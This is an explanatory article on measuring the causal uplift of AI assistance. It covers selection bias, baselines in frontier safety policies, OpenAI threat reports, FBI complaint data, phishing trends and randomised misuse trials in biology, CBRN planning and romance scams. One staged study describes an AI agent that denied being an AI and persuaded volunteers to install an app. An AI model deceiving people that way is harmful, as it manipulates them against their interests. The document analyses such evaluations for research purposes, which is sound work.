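# Estimating the causal uplift of AI assistance from observational deployment data

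## Uplift as a causal quantity

Uplift is the change in an outcome that AI assistance causes, compared with what would have happened without the AI. The outcome might be a programmer's weekly output, a student's exam mark or the sum a fraudster steals in a month, and the change may be good, bad or zero. AI companies use uplift in their safety policies to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Employers want to measure it to see whether the software they paid for helps.

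The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, which assigns access to the AI by lottery. Researchers can run trials on tasks they can stage, but not on real fraud or cybercrime. Evidence on those harms has to come from observational deployment data, in which people chose for themselves whether to use an AI system.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for trials of AI assistance, lists several conflicting uses of "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, have used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has occasionally used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, with no human involved. RAND's broad sense is the useful one for causal work, provided it also covers losses,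 since assistance may make performance worse.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

For a given person and task, Y(1) is the outcome if the person has AI, and Y(0) is the outcome if the same person, at the same moment, does not. These are the person's potential outcomes, and the uplift to that person is Y(1) − Y(0). The notation goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923, and Donald Rubin brought it into general use from the 1970s.

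Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. A fraudster who wrote March's emails with a chatbot did not also write them without one. The outcome that did not happen is the counterfactual. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called our inability to observe both outcomes the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Scott Cunningham's textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* compares counterfactuals to unicorns, which don't exist, rather than to lost car keys, which exist somewhere.

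Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between trials, so that yesterday's result without the treatment can stand in for today's. This works well enough for laboratory equipment but badly for people, because someone who has done a task with AI has learned something about it and can no longer attempt it fresh without AI. The second is to estimate an average effect over a group instead of an effect for each individual, using some people to learn about Y(1) and others to learn about Y(0).

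Uplift depends on which people are included in the average. The average effect covers everyone in the population, whether or not they use AI, while the effect on the treated covers only those who use it. The two would be the same if AI helped everyone equally, but it rarely does.

### Why users and non-users differ

Suppose 65% of people who used AI on a task succeeded, compared with 40% of those who did not. Suppose also that the users would have succeeded 60% of the time without AI, because they were more experienced, were more motivated, or had easier tasks. Then AI raised the users' success rate by 5 percentage points, and the other 20 points of the gap would have existed without it. No researcher could directly observe the 60% rate.

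The arithmetic holds in general. Writing E[ ] for an average within a group:

Observed gap = E[Y(1) among users] − E[Y(0) among non-users]

Add and subtract the users' own outcome without AI, E[Y(0) among users], and the gap splits in two:

Observed gap = (E[Y(1) among users] − E[Y(0) among users]) + (E[Y(0) among users] − E[Y(0) among non-users])

The first bracket is the effect on the treated, 65 − 60 = 5 points. The second is selection bias, the 60 − 40 = 20 points of the gap that would exist even if the AI had no effect.

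Calculating the average effect also requires the gain that non-users would have had. Suppose that gain is 15 points and that 30% of the population are users.

| | Share of people | Success without AI | Success with AI | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 30% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Non-users | 70% | 40% | 55% | 40% |

The average effect is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 15 = 12 points. The same population therefore has a raw gap of 25 points, an average effect of 12 and an effect on the treated of 5, all of which are correct because they measure different quantities.

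A retailer gave its software engineers an AI coding assistant in the second half of 2024. *AI Revolution, Meet the Credibility Revolution*, a post by a co-founder of the analytics firm Workhelix, reports that engineers who took up the assistant submitted and completed over 40% more pieces of code than those who did not. But the adopters had been ahead before the assistant arrived. When Workhelix, which studied the data, estimated what they would have done without AI, the gain fell to about 12%. Those figures imply that the adopters would have produced roughly 25% more than their colleagues without AI (1.40 ÷ 1.12 = 1.25). The post advertises the firm's services and doesn't explain how it built the counterfactual, so the 12% deserves some caution. The adopters' earlier lead doesn't depend on a model, since the firm could observe it directly in the records.

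Selection can also bias the estimate downward, sometimes enough to reverse its sign. Cunningham gives the example of a doctor who knows exactly which patients will gain from a ventilator and treats only those. Among his ten hypothetical patients, the treated gain 4.4 years of life on average. But they are also much sicker, and without ventilators would have lived 4.8 years less than the untreated patients. The raw difference between the groups is therefore 4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4 years, which makes ventilators appear to shorten life.

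Both patterns are plausible in misuse. If experienced criminals adopt AI first, as the retailer's better engineers did, comparing users with non-users will exaggerate the AI's contribution. If the adopters are mainly novices who could not manage without it, the comparison may show little or no difference even though AI helps them a great deal. An analyst who doesn't know who adopts AI and why cannot tell whether the raw gap overstates or understates the uplift.

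### Being offered AI and using it

Many people with access to an AI system don't use it. The access effect is the average effect of giving people access, whether or not they use it. In trials, it is usually called the intention-to-treat effect. The use effect is the average effect on the people who use the AI, also called the effect on the treated. In the example, if the whole population has access and 30% use the AI, the access effect is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, assuming that access has no effect on people who don't use it.

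A small access effect can therefore accompany a large use effect. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the phrase "AI access or use" often covers both, as in the definition that opens the *Principles and Guidelines*. Companies and governments control access when they release, restrict or withdraw a model, so the access effect is usually more relevant to policy. The use effect is closer to what people mean when they ask whether AI assistance works. Dividing the access effect by the share of people who took up the offer sometimes recovers a use effect, but only for compliers, the people whose use responds to the offer.

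The access effect also changes over time even when the AI does not. If take-up in the example rose from 30% to everyone, the access effect would rise from 1.5 points to 12, because the late adopters have the most to gain. An estimate from the first months after a release describes the early adopters, and there is no reason to think the rest resemble them.

### Compared with what

For Holland "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", and in AI the other cause is seldom nothing. The 60% in the example assumed that users without AI would still have had web search. With other assumptions about what they would have fallen back on, the same model doing the same work has a quite different uplift:

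| Baseline | Users' success on that baseline | Success with the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference books, no internet | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| Web search, no AI | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Last year's model | 63% | 65% | 2 points |

AI companies use different rows of this table. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) evaluates whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards known biological or chemical threats relative to the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that predates ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same 2021 baseline for its middle tier, and compares the model with public information and search engines in the tier below. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a baseline that changes over time. When Google decides whether it can release a model that has reached a misuse threshold, it considers, among other things,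 what other public models can already do, reasoning that one more model adds little risk if the others are as capable and have few safeguards.

Cyber policies often specify no baseline. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three companies and found that only Google DeepMind's specified a counterfactual, "without generative AI". OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. A model can cross a threshold defined only by capability and still provide no uplift if attackers already have something equally good.

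A moving baseline can hide cumulative risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with its rivals is useful for judging one release, but warns that a policy built on that comparison could let overall risk grow exponentially. If each of ten successive models adds 2 points to the success rate, no single release looks worth stopping, yet the total increase is 20 points. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers a related case, in which another developer raises the baseline risk for everyone by releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its own safeguards in that case, provided that it discloses the adjustment publicly, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer.

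A fixed baseline avoids the ratchet but is hard to measure, because the conditions of 2021 no longer exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a baseline without language models, estimated from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports that experts then review. That is reasonable, but the historical data gets older every year, and crime in 2026 would have differed from crime in 2021 even without AI. Trials have trouble with baselines too. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners who run them, and shifting user baselines were among the difficulties they described. In deployment data the comparison group usually has some AI too, so an analyst can mostly estimate only uplift over a mixture of search engines and rival models, even if the policy calls for a different baseline.

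### One person's uplift and a society's total

Everything so far concerns success per person or per attempt, but policymakers care about the total harm from misuse. Anterola and colleagues model this as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm done by each success. AI can affect any of these three factors.

Suppose there are 1,000 attempted frauds a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $10,000, for a total loss of $1 million. If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 12%, the total rises to $1.2 million. If AI also makes fraud so cheap that attempts triple, the total rises to $3.6 million. Even a well-run study of success rates would find an uplift of 2 percentage points in both cases and miss nearly all of the added losses in the second.

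The opposite error is also possible. Anterola and colleagues compute the chance that a cyberattack succeeds by multiplying the chances of its successive phases, because every phase has to work. With five phases at 50% each, about 3.1% of attacks succeed. AI that raises one phase by 25 percentage points, from 50% to 75%, raises the success rate of the whole attack by only about 1.6 points, to 4.7%. Some gains also cancel when everybody has them. Job applicants may each write a better letter with AI, but the number of jobs stays the same, so one applicant's gain comes at another's expense. Fraudsters competing for the same victims could be in a similar position. Defenders use AI too, so total harm may fall even if every attacker who uses AI does better than he would have without it.

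Totals are also hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An AI contribution of 5% would be $25 billion, far smaller than the uncertainty in that estimate. A consistent yearly series could show a change even if its level were wrong, but only if the errors stayed the same from year to year.

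### What deployment data contain

The company that runs an AI system has detailed records of what people do on that system. Its logs typically hold the prompts and responses (for as long as its retention rules allow), the time of each, the model version and any tools the model called. Its account records add the sign-up date, subscription, payment details and rough location. An analyst can use these records to work out when people adopted the system, how heavily they use it and often what kinds of task they use it for. Automated classifiers may also have flagged some conversations as suspicious.

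The logs mostly lack Y, the outcome. A log can record that someone asked for a persuasive email to a bank's customers, but not whether the email was sent, whether it deceived anyone or how much money was lost. Banks, police forces, employers and schools hold the outcome data, and linking it to accounts is legally and technically difficult. The logs also omit people without accounts, so any comparison group has to come from elsewhere.

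A subtler gap in a company's records is the use of rival systems. The recorded adoption date is when someone first used that company's product, which for many people is when they switched from another. A before-and-after comparison around that date appears to compare AI with no AI, but for these people it compares one model with another. Rival use can also distort the comparison between users and apparent non-users. If half the non-users in the worked example were using a rival that gave them the same 5 points, their observed success would be 42.5%, and the raw gap would shrink to 22.5 points although the AI had not changed. No provider has records of models that people download and run on their own machines, and careful criminals have good reason to prefer them. Accounts also don't match people one to one, since one offender may hold twenty accounts and a single business account may serve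 thousands of customers.

### Identification

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is designed to estimate, defined by whose outcome is measured, which AI is used, what the baseline is, and what period is covered. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for reporting results that requires researchers to state most of these details, with blanks for the population, the access condition, the estimated change, the counterfactual and the study period. A claim that does not fit the template probably goes beyond the evidence for it.

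That quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions together determine its value. In the earlier example, the researcher sees 65% success among users and 40% among non-users. These figures are equally consistent with users having a 60% success rate without AI, in which case AI added 5 points, a 40% rate, in which case it added 25, or a 70% rate, in which case it lowered their success by 5. More observations would make the 65% and 40% estimates more precise, but they would not help distinguish these possibilities, which differ only in the users' success rate without AI, a number no one observes.

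Cunningham shows this with a simulation of 100,000 patients in which the true average gain from treatment is 0.59 years. When an all-knowing doctor assigns treatment, the raw comparison gives 0.24 years, and the large sample doesn't correct the error. When a careless doctor treats the first 50,000 patients to arrive, the comparison gives 0.56 years. The careless doctor is worse for patients, but his choices allow a much more accurate estimate because they are unrelated to how anyone would have fared. Analysts studying real AI users can't choose how people come to use the AI, so they have to argue, from what is known about that process, that some part of it was also unrelated to how users would have fared.

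## Reports of misuse and counts of incidents

Most public evidence on AI misuse has no comparison group. AI companies describe the accounts they have banned, police forces publish complaint totals, and several organisations keep databases of incidents taken largely from the news. Unlike staged tasks, these sources show that real criminals use AI and what they use it for. But to compare success with and without AI, an analyst needs the numbers of successful and failed attempts in each group. Company reports cover some AI-assisted attempts but do not separate successes from failures. Complaint totals cover some of the crimes that reached a victim, and mostly do not indicate whether AI played a part.

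### What a threat report counts

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a network of ChatGPT accounts probably run from around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have often linked to scam compounds. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the operators ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. They used ChatGPT to invent personas, write and translate messages to targets, and record their workers' debts and fines.

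The report counts one network but doesn't give the number of accounts, and OpenAI doesn't know the total losses. The report's only figure for scale, that the operation "may have interacted with hundreds of targets", comes from the scammers' messages. Those messages also mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses.

Within a week, the figure was being reported with more certainty. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had evidence of "hundreds" of victims losing "thousands of dollars", although a target is anyone the scammers contacted, and many targets will have paid nothing. Resemble AI's *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes*, an incident-database entry on the case, relies on reports of the same announcement. It counts the whole network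 as one incident and adds that AI reportedly reduced the effort of writing lures. That is a claim about uplift, but OpenAI's report contains no estimate of the effort saved. Databases built this way count announcements and news stories, so their totals grow whenever companies publish more.

OpenAI's next large report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, came out on 8 October 2026 and covers two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, writes that OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 out of 6 for severity and the Iranian one 4, the first time it had reported campaigns it considered high-impact. Yet the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian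 and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did use it to forge leaked documents, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, but local staff who didn't know whom they worked for seem to have produced much of the published research. In August, by contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an operation that OpenAI had found through AI-generated social media posts and that appears to have reached relatively small audiences. The severity rating applies to the whole operation, and AI's share of the work does not necessarily rise with it.

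The count of cases also depends on how OpenAI finds them. WhatsApp supplied the lead in the Poipet case, and a tip from Meta led to an earlier Cambodian network that ran a job scam (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes another group that sent one of its bulk text messages to an OpenAI investigator. More tips would produce more reports even if the scammers changed nothing. The cases found are also unlikely to be typical, because a gang that runs its payroll through a chatbot leaves more traces than one that uses it for an occasional translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that banned actors increasingly appeared to use several AI models, so one provider may see only part of an operation it detects.

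### What a complaint counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the public through a website. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) recorded 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for the year, with losses up 26% on 2024. The same person may file more than one complaint, and each complaint has a single crime type even if the case involved several. Ransomware losses exclude lost business, and some victims give no amount. AARP (2026), the American organisation for older people, thinks the figures are probably a fraction of the true toll because so much fraud goes unreported.

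The 2025 report also lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, 2.2% of the total, with losses of $893 million, 4.3% of the total. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it refers to artificial intelligence, whether or not there is evidence that the criminal used AI. The label would therefore include a victim who put money into a fake AI company but miss one who answered a chatbot-written email without suspecting its origin. About 6% of investment-fraud complaints mention AI, compared with 0.4% of complaints about phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or money). This difference is consistent with how the label works, since investment scams often feature AI openly, for instance in fake videos of celebrities, while a phishing email gives its reader little reason to think of AI.

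Complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud. The FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but it could also mean that most of the scams didn't use AI. The FBI's comparison with earlier years has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine yet.

Even the older categories can move in ways that crime alone is unlikely to explain:

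| Phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complainants | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Aged 60 and over | 2,856 | 23,252 | 48,064 |
| Everyone else, including those who gave no age | 296,022 | 170,155 | 143,497 |

Phishing complaints from older people rose seventeenfold in two years, while total phishing complaints fell by more than a third. Criminals may have turned towards older targets, but a shift that large looks more like a change in how people filed complaints or how the FBI classified them. Tech-support complaints from the same age group rose by only about a fifth over the same period, so a general increase in older people stating their age would not explain it. Someone who treated these counts as a measure of crime could use the middle row to argue that AI had made phishing much worse for older people, or use the top row equally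 well to argue the opposite.

### Reports can double while incidents stay flat

The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose fraudsters deceive 50,000 people a year in some country and 10% of the victims report it, so there are 5,000 reports. The next year, banks add a link to the reporting site in their apps, and the share rises to 20%. The number of reports doubles to 10,000, although the number of victims hasn't changed.

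The number of AI-related complaints can grow faster than the total, even if criminals use AI no more than before. If 1% of 5,000 complaints mention AI in the first year, the count is 50. If complaints double to 10,000 in the second year and news coverage of deepfakes raises the share that mention AI to 2%, the count quadruples to 200.

Japan's Council of Anti-Phishing received 82,338 reports in August 2026, 24.5% more than in July, while the number of web addresses in those reports fell by 8.0% to 39,800, according to Security NEXT's *フィッシング攻撃の報告数が増加* (2026), an article from a Japanese security news site. Neither number is a count of attacks, since one attack may use many addresses, and someone who saw only one of them would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. In the United States, Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026) lists reports and attacks separately, with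 1,536,540 reports and 1,028,332 attacks from February to April 2026, or about three reports for every two attacks.

The number of misuse cases a provider announces is the number of AI-assisted offences, times the share that use its product, times the share of those that it detects. Better detection will therefore make a provider's misuse problem seem to grow, while a provider that doesn't look for misuse will seem to have none.

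### A confirmed case of AI use

Even if investigators knew of every crime in which the offender used AI, they would not know the uplift, because some of those offenders would have succeeded anyway. In the previous section's example, where AI raised users' success rate from 60% to 65%, 60 of every 65 successful crimes would have happened without AI and AI caused the other five, assuming it never made an attempt fail that would otherwise have succeeded. A complete incident database would list all 65, but the individual entries would not show which five AI caused.

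The threat reports suggest that many offenders had alternatives to AI. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that most of the scam activity it had disrupted fitted AI into existing playbooks. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as translation, which other software can also do. These scams would probably have continued without ChatGPT, but it could still have provided some uplift. OpenAI also described AI as the scammers' tool for scaling and efficiency, and instant translation might let the same staff approach several times as many people. To measure that gain, an analyst would need to know how many people the scammers would have contacted using their previous methods, which can't be determined from their ChatGPT logs.

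For the same reason, the FBI's $893 million could be higher or lower than the losses that AI caused. It may include frauds that did not involve AI or would have happened without it, and it may omit frauds whose victims did not notice the AI.

### People also use AI against scams

Threat reports focus on offenders, but potential victims can use the same tools. OpenAI has seen evidence of people using ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams "millions of times a month", and estimates that people do this up to three times more often than they use it for scams. For every scam operation in its October 2025 report, OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT help people correctly recognise that scam.

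This could mean that ChatGPT reduces fraud overall. But the ratio compares numbers of uses, not amounts of money. With three checks for every scam-related use, the average check would have to prevent more than a third of the loss that the average scam-related use causes. Checks might well prevent that much if a single one stops someone from sending their savings to a fake broker, but they might not if most people who check a message were already suspicious and would have deleted it. One scammer's request can also produce a script that goes to thousands of people, whereas a check usually protects one person.

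Both defensive and fraudulent use need a counterfactual, since some people who asked ChatGPT about a message would otherwise have asked a relative or searched the web, and some scammers would have used another translator. Detection also affects OpenAI's estimate. Scammers try to disguise what they are doing, while people checking a suspicious text have no reason to, which would inflate the ratio of defensive to fraudulent use. OpenAI also has an interest in the answer. A list of banned accounts therefore cannot show whether the net effect is harmful or beneficial. Defensive use could also distort the complaint figures. If a chatbot tells people who have lost money to report it, complaints may rise because of AI while fraud falls.

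### Did phishing surge after ChatGPT?

Even if incident lists can't establish uplift, a large effect might still be visible in the total number of incidents. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, two researchers at Cisco, used this reasoning in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) to argue that AI had mattered less than people feared. Laboratory studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, so one would naively expect a large increase in reported attacks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But phishing complaints to the FBI did not rise notably in 2023. Attacks recorded by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry consortium, rose gradually until March 2023, dropped suddenly, and then seemed stable. The APWG attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names.

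Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred that writing the email is probably not what limits phishers. If attacks fall sharply when phishers lose a supply of free web addresses, but do not rise when they gain free AI writing help, the limit is more likely to be the addresses. They also cite an argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest, in which case better writing would not help them.

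The APWG combines reports from member companies, research partners and the public, and its counts now extend well beyond the period the two researchers examined. The figures below for 2022 and 2023 come from its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2023), those for 2025 from APWG (2025) and APWG (2026), and those for 2026 from Rijo (2026), in *Explaining phishing*.

| Quarter | Phishing attacks |
|---|---|
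| July–September 2022 | 1,270,883 |
| October–December 2022 | 888,585 |
| January–March 2023 | 1,624,144 |
| April–June 2023 | 1,286,208 |
| January–March 2025 | 1,003,924 |
| April–June 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| July–September 2025 | 892,494 |
| October–December 2025 | 853,244 |
| January–March 2026 | 971,181 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,069,681 |

The series swings widely for reasons unrelated to language models. It rose 83% from the last quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, a jump that could have been mistaken for an effect of the release. But by June 2023 the monthly count was the lowest since November 2021. The series has not climbed over the longer run, and the second quarter of 2026 was 17% below the same quarter of 2023, despite far better models and far more users.

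The best reply is that AI could raise the share of recipients who fall for a phishing message, or the amount each of them loses, without increasing the number of attacks the APWG counts. It could also help most with scams that depend on long conversations, where the criminals' main cost is the labour of chatting in the victim's language. OpenAI keeps finding such scams, and the FBI's figures for them have risen. Between 2023 and 2025, investment-fraud complaints rose from 39,570 to 72,984, with losses growing from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion, and government-impersonation complaints more than doubled. AI is one of several possible causes. The FBI attributes much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers, and cheap forced labour could also explain the growth.

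A flat count is also weak evidence that AI had no effect when other factors were pushing the count down. Without ChatGPT, the closure of Freenom might have cut phishing further than it did. Gaps in reporting can also lower the count. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) notes that email systems sometimes block users from forwarding phishing messages to APWG because they classify the reports as dangerous. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggested that criminals may adopt new tools gradually, in which case the increase would come later.

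Some recent counts suggest that phishing and online scams are increasing. The APWG counted 425,808 phishing attacks in June 2026, its highest monthly total since April 2023. *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint detected 1.5 times as much phishing worldwide as a year earlier and 4.5 times as much in Europe. *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that online scam detections by Akamai, another security company, doubled between July 2025 and June 2026. But a vendor's detections can rise when it gains customers or improves its software, and phishing complaints to the FBI barely changed between 2024 and 2025.

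The phishing counts are therefore evidence against the specific prediction that ChatGPT would quickly multiply the volume of phishing. Neither they nor the increases of 2026 establish the size of AI's effect on fraud, because that requires an estimate of what the counts would have been without AI. Researchers have attempted such an estimate with a time series of malicious IP reports. For rare crimes, the totals may be too small to reveal even a substantial change.

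## Randomised uplift trials

A randomised trial provides the comparison group that threat reports and complaint totals lack. Researchers recruit people, randomly give them access to either the AI or a baseline such as web search, and set everyone the same task. Ideally, the people who score the results don't know who had the AI. The estimated uplift is the AI group's average score minus the baseline group's.

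Random assignment makes it fair to subtract one group's average outcome from the other's, because assignment does not depend on skill or motivation. The two groups would on average have done equally well without AI, so the selection bias averages out to zero. The trial estimates the effect of having access to AI.

Luck can still put the better people in one group. When the outcome is success or failure, the standard error measures how large such accidents usually are:

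Standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI, and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With 75 people in each group and success rates near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points and the interval extends 16 points each way, so a real uplift of 10 points could easily be missed. Many trials have fewer than 150 participants in total. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in interviews with practitioners had a median of 110.

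### Trials of weapons planning and laboratory work

The first misuse trials to attract wide attention appeared in early 2024 and concerned biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises a RAND study that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model from summer 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64, meaning that if the AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time). OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 biologists and students, half of whom had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The AI group's answers were more accurate by less than one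 point on a ten-point scale, which was also not statistically significant. Both samples were too small to rule out a moderate uplift, and both studies tested 2023 models and scored written answers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the help carried over to a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

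The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance: completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). By the formula above, the difference of −1.4 points has a standard error of 3.8 points, which gives a rough interval from 9 points worse to 6 points better. The researchers had expected far more people to succeed:

| Completion of the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet plus AI |
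|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was therefore unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's success rate, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is weak evidence against the tripling or quadrupling that some people feared.

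The AI group made more partial progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059). A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the researchers chose to pool the tasks only after low completion rates had weakened their planned analysis, so the pooled estimate is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

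Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell-growing gap was wider, 80% against 63%, and statistically significant. Random assignment protects this comparison less well against bias, because attendance came after the draw. If AI encouraged weaker participants to stay, or bored stronger ones into leaving, the remaining groups would differ in more than their access to AI. Similar numbers in each group attended fewer than 35 sessions (13 with AI and 12 without), which is reassuring but doesn't show that they were similar people.

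Novices gained much more on biology problems they could solve at a computer, where AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). In the laboratory, both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because much of the work depends on technique that is easier to watch than to read about. A large uplift on written questions can therefore overstate how much AI helps with the physical work those questions are about.

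The study by Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and used an unreleased Amazon model. Its 527 red teams were non-experts who played attackers and wrote plans. One group planned with web search alone, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers counted an uplift as material only if some score improved by at least 10% of its scale, the improvement was statistically significant, and both conditions held for writing a plan and for revising one.

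Only the radiological plans met that test. After further safety training and changes to its content filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Specialists rated 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as showing expert-level instruction, but the uplift was not material. A model can therefore give expert-level help without greatly improving on what people can do with a search engine, although a strict test will also miss some real gains.

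Two features of the design weaken its estimates. Everyone who revised a plan on the second day had the model, so the improvement from revision includes whatever an extra day's thought would have added. The researchers also tried to give each group the same mix of experience with language models. This removes one known difference between the groups but, unlike random assignment, does not address unmeasured differences.

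### A week of staged romance

Romance-baiting scammers befriend strangers online for weeks or months before steering them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the befriending stage over seven days. Its 22 volunteers believed they were helping with research on online relationships, and each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners. One partner was a trained human and the other was an AI agent that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and denied being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (four people).

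Every volunteer met both partners, which controls for differences between volunteers but not between the partners. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, each with its own pretext, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out.

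With so few people, the strength of the evidence also depends on how many agreed to both requests. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, an exact test on the six who obeyed only the AI gives p = 0.03. If no one obeyed both, the same percentages give p = 0.18. The volunteers' ratings are firmer evidence, since they trusted the AI significantly more than the human (p = 0.007) and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

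The experiment compared an AI with a human, so it measured the effect of replacing a scammer with AI. Measuring uplift to a scammer would require comparing people using a chatbot with similar people working without one. Scammers working with a chatbot would also have been closer to actual practice. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish, translate and draft messages that a human then sent. Insiders also said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for an AI to run the conversations.

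### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Once most people use AI, researchers can learn about its effects by taking it away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users between May and July 2026 and assigned them by lottery to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The study included the one-day group so that everyone would abstain for some time, which reduces the risk that people report feeling better because they think the researchers expect it.

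Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. People who had gone without AI also reported seeing more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. Most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks, so a study limited to companion chatbots would have missed this effect.

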